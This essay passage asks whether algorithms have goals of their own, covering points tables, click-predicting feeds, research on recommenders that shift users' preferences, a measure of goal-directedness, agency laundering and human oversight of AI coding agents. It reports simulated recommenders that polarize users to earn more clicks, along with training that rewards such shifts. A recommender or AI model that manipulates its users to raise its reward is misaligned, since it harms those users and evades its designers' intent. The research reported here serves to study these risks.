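The points table doesn't pursue a goal on its own. The goal, if there is one, belongs to the legislators who set the cutoff at 14. Suppose jail before trial began to make people more likely to commit crimes years later. Analysts who fit points to the records of released defendants would still get the same table, because they estimate what those defendants do before trial, not what jail does to people. Legislators, however, might well pick a different cutoff.

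A feed trained to predict clicks is, together with its training, goal-directed toward immediate clicks but not toward long-term engagement. If people stopped clicking on celebrity news, retraining would lower the predicted clicks and the feed would show less of it. But if celebrity news got as many clicks as ever and began to make people tire of the app a month later, the feed would keep showing it, because the predictions would stay the same. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on long-term engagement would probably show less of it, because the clicks lost later would reduce its reward.

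| System, including its training or design | If outputs got a different response at once | If outputs changed people's later behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points table | Same scores | Same scores |
| Recommender trained to predict clicks | Different ranking | Usually the same ranking |
| Recommender trained on long-term engagement | Different ranking | Different ranking |

The table includes the word "usually" because of a problem with one proposed way to make recommenders safer. Other researchers had suggested rewarding recommenders for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks, so that changing those opinions would not increase the reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on the data used to train the model. Engineers commonly train such models on past clicks, including clicks from people whose opinions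 earlier recommendations had already changed. If people became easier to influence, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, even though its reward is defined only in terms of their original opinions.

### A formula for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how goal-directed a system is, instead of a yes or no answer. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to attribute a goal to something if doing so helps to predict its behavior. The method is to take a possible goal, predict how something with that goal would behave at every level of skill, and measure how much better the best of these predictions is than a random guess.

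For a single choice among n actions, let U(a) be how well action *a* serves the possible goal. The predicted probability of each action is

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U),

where the sum covers all n actions. The number β stands for skill. At zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. The measure is then

goal-directedness = the maximum over β of the average of [ln P(a) − ln(1/n)],

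where ln is the natural logarithm and the average covers the actions the system actually takes. Over a series of choices, the differences add up.

MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The arithmetic is the same for a feed that picks the more clickable of two posts 80% of the time. The best model also predicts 80%, so its average logarithm is

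0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess gets ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the feed's goal-directedness toward clicks is 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the feed always picked the more clickable of two posts, and 7.3 if it always picked the most clickable of 1,500, because that is much less likely to happen by accident. Scores are therefore comparable only between choices with a similar number of options.

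A system cannot score above zero for a goal it cannot affect. One that always picks the *worst* action scores as high as one that always picks the best, since consistent failure isn't an accident either. When the goal is unknown, the method can search through many candidates. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using this search on a recommender suspected of influencing its users' preferences in some unknown direction.

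The measure has a serious weakness. Under the imaginary law that jails everyone with 14 points or more and releases everyone else, the goal "high scorers in jail, low scorers at home" would predict every outcome perfectly. The table would therefore get the maximum score of 0.69, although it fails Kenton and colleagues' test. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system without randomness looks fully goal-directed toward its own outputs. The measure is informative only for outcomes further away, such as whether defendants come to court, and someone has to choose those outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from ones that merely fit past behavior.

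So far they have tried the measure only in small simulations, such as a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. It also requires running different policies in the system's environment, not just observing the existing one. For a feed, that would mean showing real users many different rankings, which is hard for anyone but the platform.

### How a click predictor can gain from changing its users

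A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate because it gets better at predicting or because its users become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the second possibility. Suppose a program predicts correctly 90% of the time for 100 of its users and 60% of the time for another 100, for an average of 75%. If half of the less predictable users leave, the average rises to 80%, although the program is no better at predicting any of them.

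The "auto-induced distributional shift" of the title is a change that a program's outputs cause in its own data, as in the feedback loop of a social media feed. It isn't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions also changes its own data by preventing some of the crashes it predicts.

An incentive to change users can exist without having any effect, because training may give the program no way to discover it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. They used a simple game to test how easily programs discover one. In each round, a program could make a move that gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round. Training rewarded only the current round, so the programs should have taken the half point, and with ordinary training they nearly always did.

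The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs now gave up the half point. Nobody had trained them to look ahead, but copies that gave it up tended to do better in later rounds, so they were more likely to be kept. A company that tests several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks could similarly favor versions that change its users, even if each version predicts only one click at a time.

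Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing an article increased a simulated user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With population-based training, the predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had programmed the users to change in these ways, so the result shows only that a training method can amplify such changes. They proposed repeatedly moving each program to a different group of users, so that it would not benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

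### Rewards that count later clicks

Reinforcement learning on long-term engagement doesn't hide the incentive at all. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the posts that match their current interests. A feed that shows one such post a day for ten days can expect 3 clicks. It could instead spend three days on posts that the user clicks on only 10% of the time, but which awaken a stronger interest in another topic. If the user then clicks on 50% of posts about that topic for the other seven days, the expected total is

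3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.5 = 3.8 clicks.

Training favors changing the user's interests if it counts all ten days equally, but may not if it counts later clicks for less. If each day's clicks count 70% as much as the previous day's, serving the user's current interests is worth 0.97 and changing them is worth 0.74. Engineers choose this discount, perhaps without thinking about its effect on users' opinions.

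*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect users' later preferences. The definition is close to Kenton and colleagues' test but applies it only to this effect on preferences.

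Researchers trained a simulated recommender to choose among left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. Each simulated user received 30 recommendations, and the recommender's reward depended on clicks. Users who saw articles from the opposing side became more likely to click on articles from their own side, an effect the researchers based loosely on studies of social media.

With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn what they liked. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then showed them left-wing articles for the rest of the session, and the users, now more partisan, clicked on these more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists didn't react to opposing articles this way, and the recommender gave them what they already liked.

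A much cruder program earned similar rewards by recommending at random for ten rounds and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Training still produced tampering every time the researchers repeated it. A company could therefore end up with a recommender that polarizes its users even when one that doesn't would have done almost as well.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares training on immediate engagement with training on long-term engagement. It measures how much simulated users valued the items they chose, judged separately by their preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

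| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term engagement with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced 31% more engagement than immediate training, but users ended up with items that had no value by their original standards. The last column shows a recommender that was also rewarded for choosing items the users would have valued by the other two standards. It produced about 30% less engagement and changed users much less.

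Training for immediate results also shifted preferences, though less, so a short horizon is only a partial safeguard. The penalty also has a drawback. People often change their tastes for good reasons, and a recommender that avoids unfamiliar changes would prevent some of these. Carroll and colleagues claim only that the changes resulting from random recommendations are probably safe, not that they lead to the best preferences.

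### From simulations to real platforms

In all of these simulations, the researchers designed the users so that recommendations would change them in a way that could increase the recommender's reward. Carroll and colleagues, for example, made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, which made them more rewarding to serve. The results show that common training methods can find and use such an opportunity, but not how often real users offer one, or whether a recommender could find it among millions of people who also change for other reasons.

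Some of the conditions for tampering exist on real platforms. Both papers report that large companies, including Facebook's owner, have used reinforcement learning in recommendation. The experiment on X found that switching on the platform's algorithm could change political opinions, but such a change can be a side effect. To show tampering, researchers would have to establish that the system selected posts *because* changing opinions would bring more engagement later. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

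The published weights for X's feed apply to a viewer's responses to a single post, such as a reply or a report, which makes it less likely that the system follows a strategy over several weeks. But the weights don't rule one out, because staff also choose between versions of the system by comparing results over time.

A platform could apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition fairly directly by training two recommenders on simulated users. The first would train on users whose tastes respond to recommendations as real users' tastes seem to. The second would train on the same users, but with fixed tastes. If the two recommenders then chose different posts for the same person, the difference would be due to the effect of recommendations on tastes. The result would be only as good as the simulation, so people outside the company, who lack its data, could hardly run this test.

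### Whose goals are they?

There is a strong case, in line with Rehak's objection, that none of these goals belong to the algorithm. A company decides to reward clicks, pays for the training and keeps the profits. Even a recommender that polarized its users would be serving an objective that people at the company chose.

Agency laundering is the practice of attributing one's own decisions to an algorithm. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, break it into five parts. Someone (1) is morally responsible for a matter, (2) gives another person or process a role in causing what happens, (3) presents that person or process as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job, (4) thereby hides how much they caused themselves, and (5) as a result fails to account for what they are responsible for.

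In one example from Rubel and colleagues, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. The head appoints a committee of people who are sure to vote against it, then tells critics that the committee decided. The critics can ask only about the committee's reasons, even though the head's reasons were the ones that mattered. Rubel and colleagues contrast this with a head who expects the same vote but appoints the committee out of a sincere belief in shared decisions. That head isn't laundering anything, because the decision to appoint a committee is the only one that needs explaining.

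By this standard, a company can truthfully say that an algorithm chose a post, as long as it also explains why it trained the algorithm on clicks. Rubel and colleagues consider Facebook's response to a 2017 scandal a clear case of laundering. ProPublica had found that Facebook's advertising system offered advertisers a category of users who described themselves as hating Jews, and suggested more categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook said that algorithms had generated the categories from what users typed into their profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, said that it had "never intended or anticipated" such a use. Rubel and colleagues don't doubt this, but they note that Facebook wanted to sell advertising with as little human monitoring as possible.

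Sandberg's statement also points to the main reply, which is that owners may neither intend nor foresee the strategies that optimization produces. Krueger and colleagues explain that a performance measure specifies only the ends, while the choice of training method helps determine the means. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the reward was based only on clicks, and the three-stage strategy emerged from training. Chan and colleagues accordingly reject the claim, quoted from earlier work, that designers control how their systems behave. They also distinguish this from a bug, which makes a system fail to do what its designers asked. A tampering recommender does exactly what it is rewarded for, but by a method nobody considered.

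The owners may still be responsible. Chan and colleagues compare them to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm that they never ordered. On Rubel and colleagues' account, people are responsible only if they had access to the relevant facts. Each published simulation makes it harder for a company to claim that it was taken by surprise, and a company that avoids testing for such effects has chosen not to know about them.

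Both sides can be right about a recommender like the simulated one, depending on what "a goal of its own" means. People chose to have it maximize clicks, but nobody chose its method, which was to make users more partisan. If the phrase covers such methods, a recommender like this can have a goal of its own. But none of these studies found an algorithm pursuing an end that competed with its reward.

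### How AI agents compare

AI agents are programs, usually built on language models, that plan a task and carry it out with software tools. They have more of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics than a feed, which can only put posts in order. A coding agent may be told only to fix a bug, and it then decides which files to read, what to change and which tests to run.

Agents can also pass Kenton and colleagues' test without retraining. If someone tells a capable agent that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it can choose a different command. A trained ranking model has no comparable way to learn that its outputs have new effects. But an agent's goal typically comes from its user's instructions and changes with every task. MacDermott and colleagues note that a measure of goal-directedness will underestimate such a system unless it takes the instruction into account.

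Recent figures show how much people delegate to AI agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic report reprinted by The Greek Courier, found that interventions by the company's staff when using its coding agent, Claude Code, fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. The agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they were not just accepting worse work. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

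The first report compares this use with what agents can do. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, only about one in a thousand of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic concludes that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them. But the two figures measure different things, because an agent may need far less time than a person for the same work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also explains that the result depends on the tasks tested, which come mainly from software engineering and research. By November 2026, METR put the task length for public models at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

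Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less control over an AI agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the results. A developer who plans carefully may rarely need to interrupt. But some of those interviewed found the agent's code hard to review and treated a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct.

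Approvals can also become a formality, as they can for a loan officer who has a minute per file. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent then has more autonomy in practice than its official level indicates. It recommends recording how long people take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject one. It also describes testing reviewers with incorrect proposals that the software blocks before they take effect, much like the test with wrong scores at the bank.
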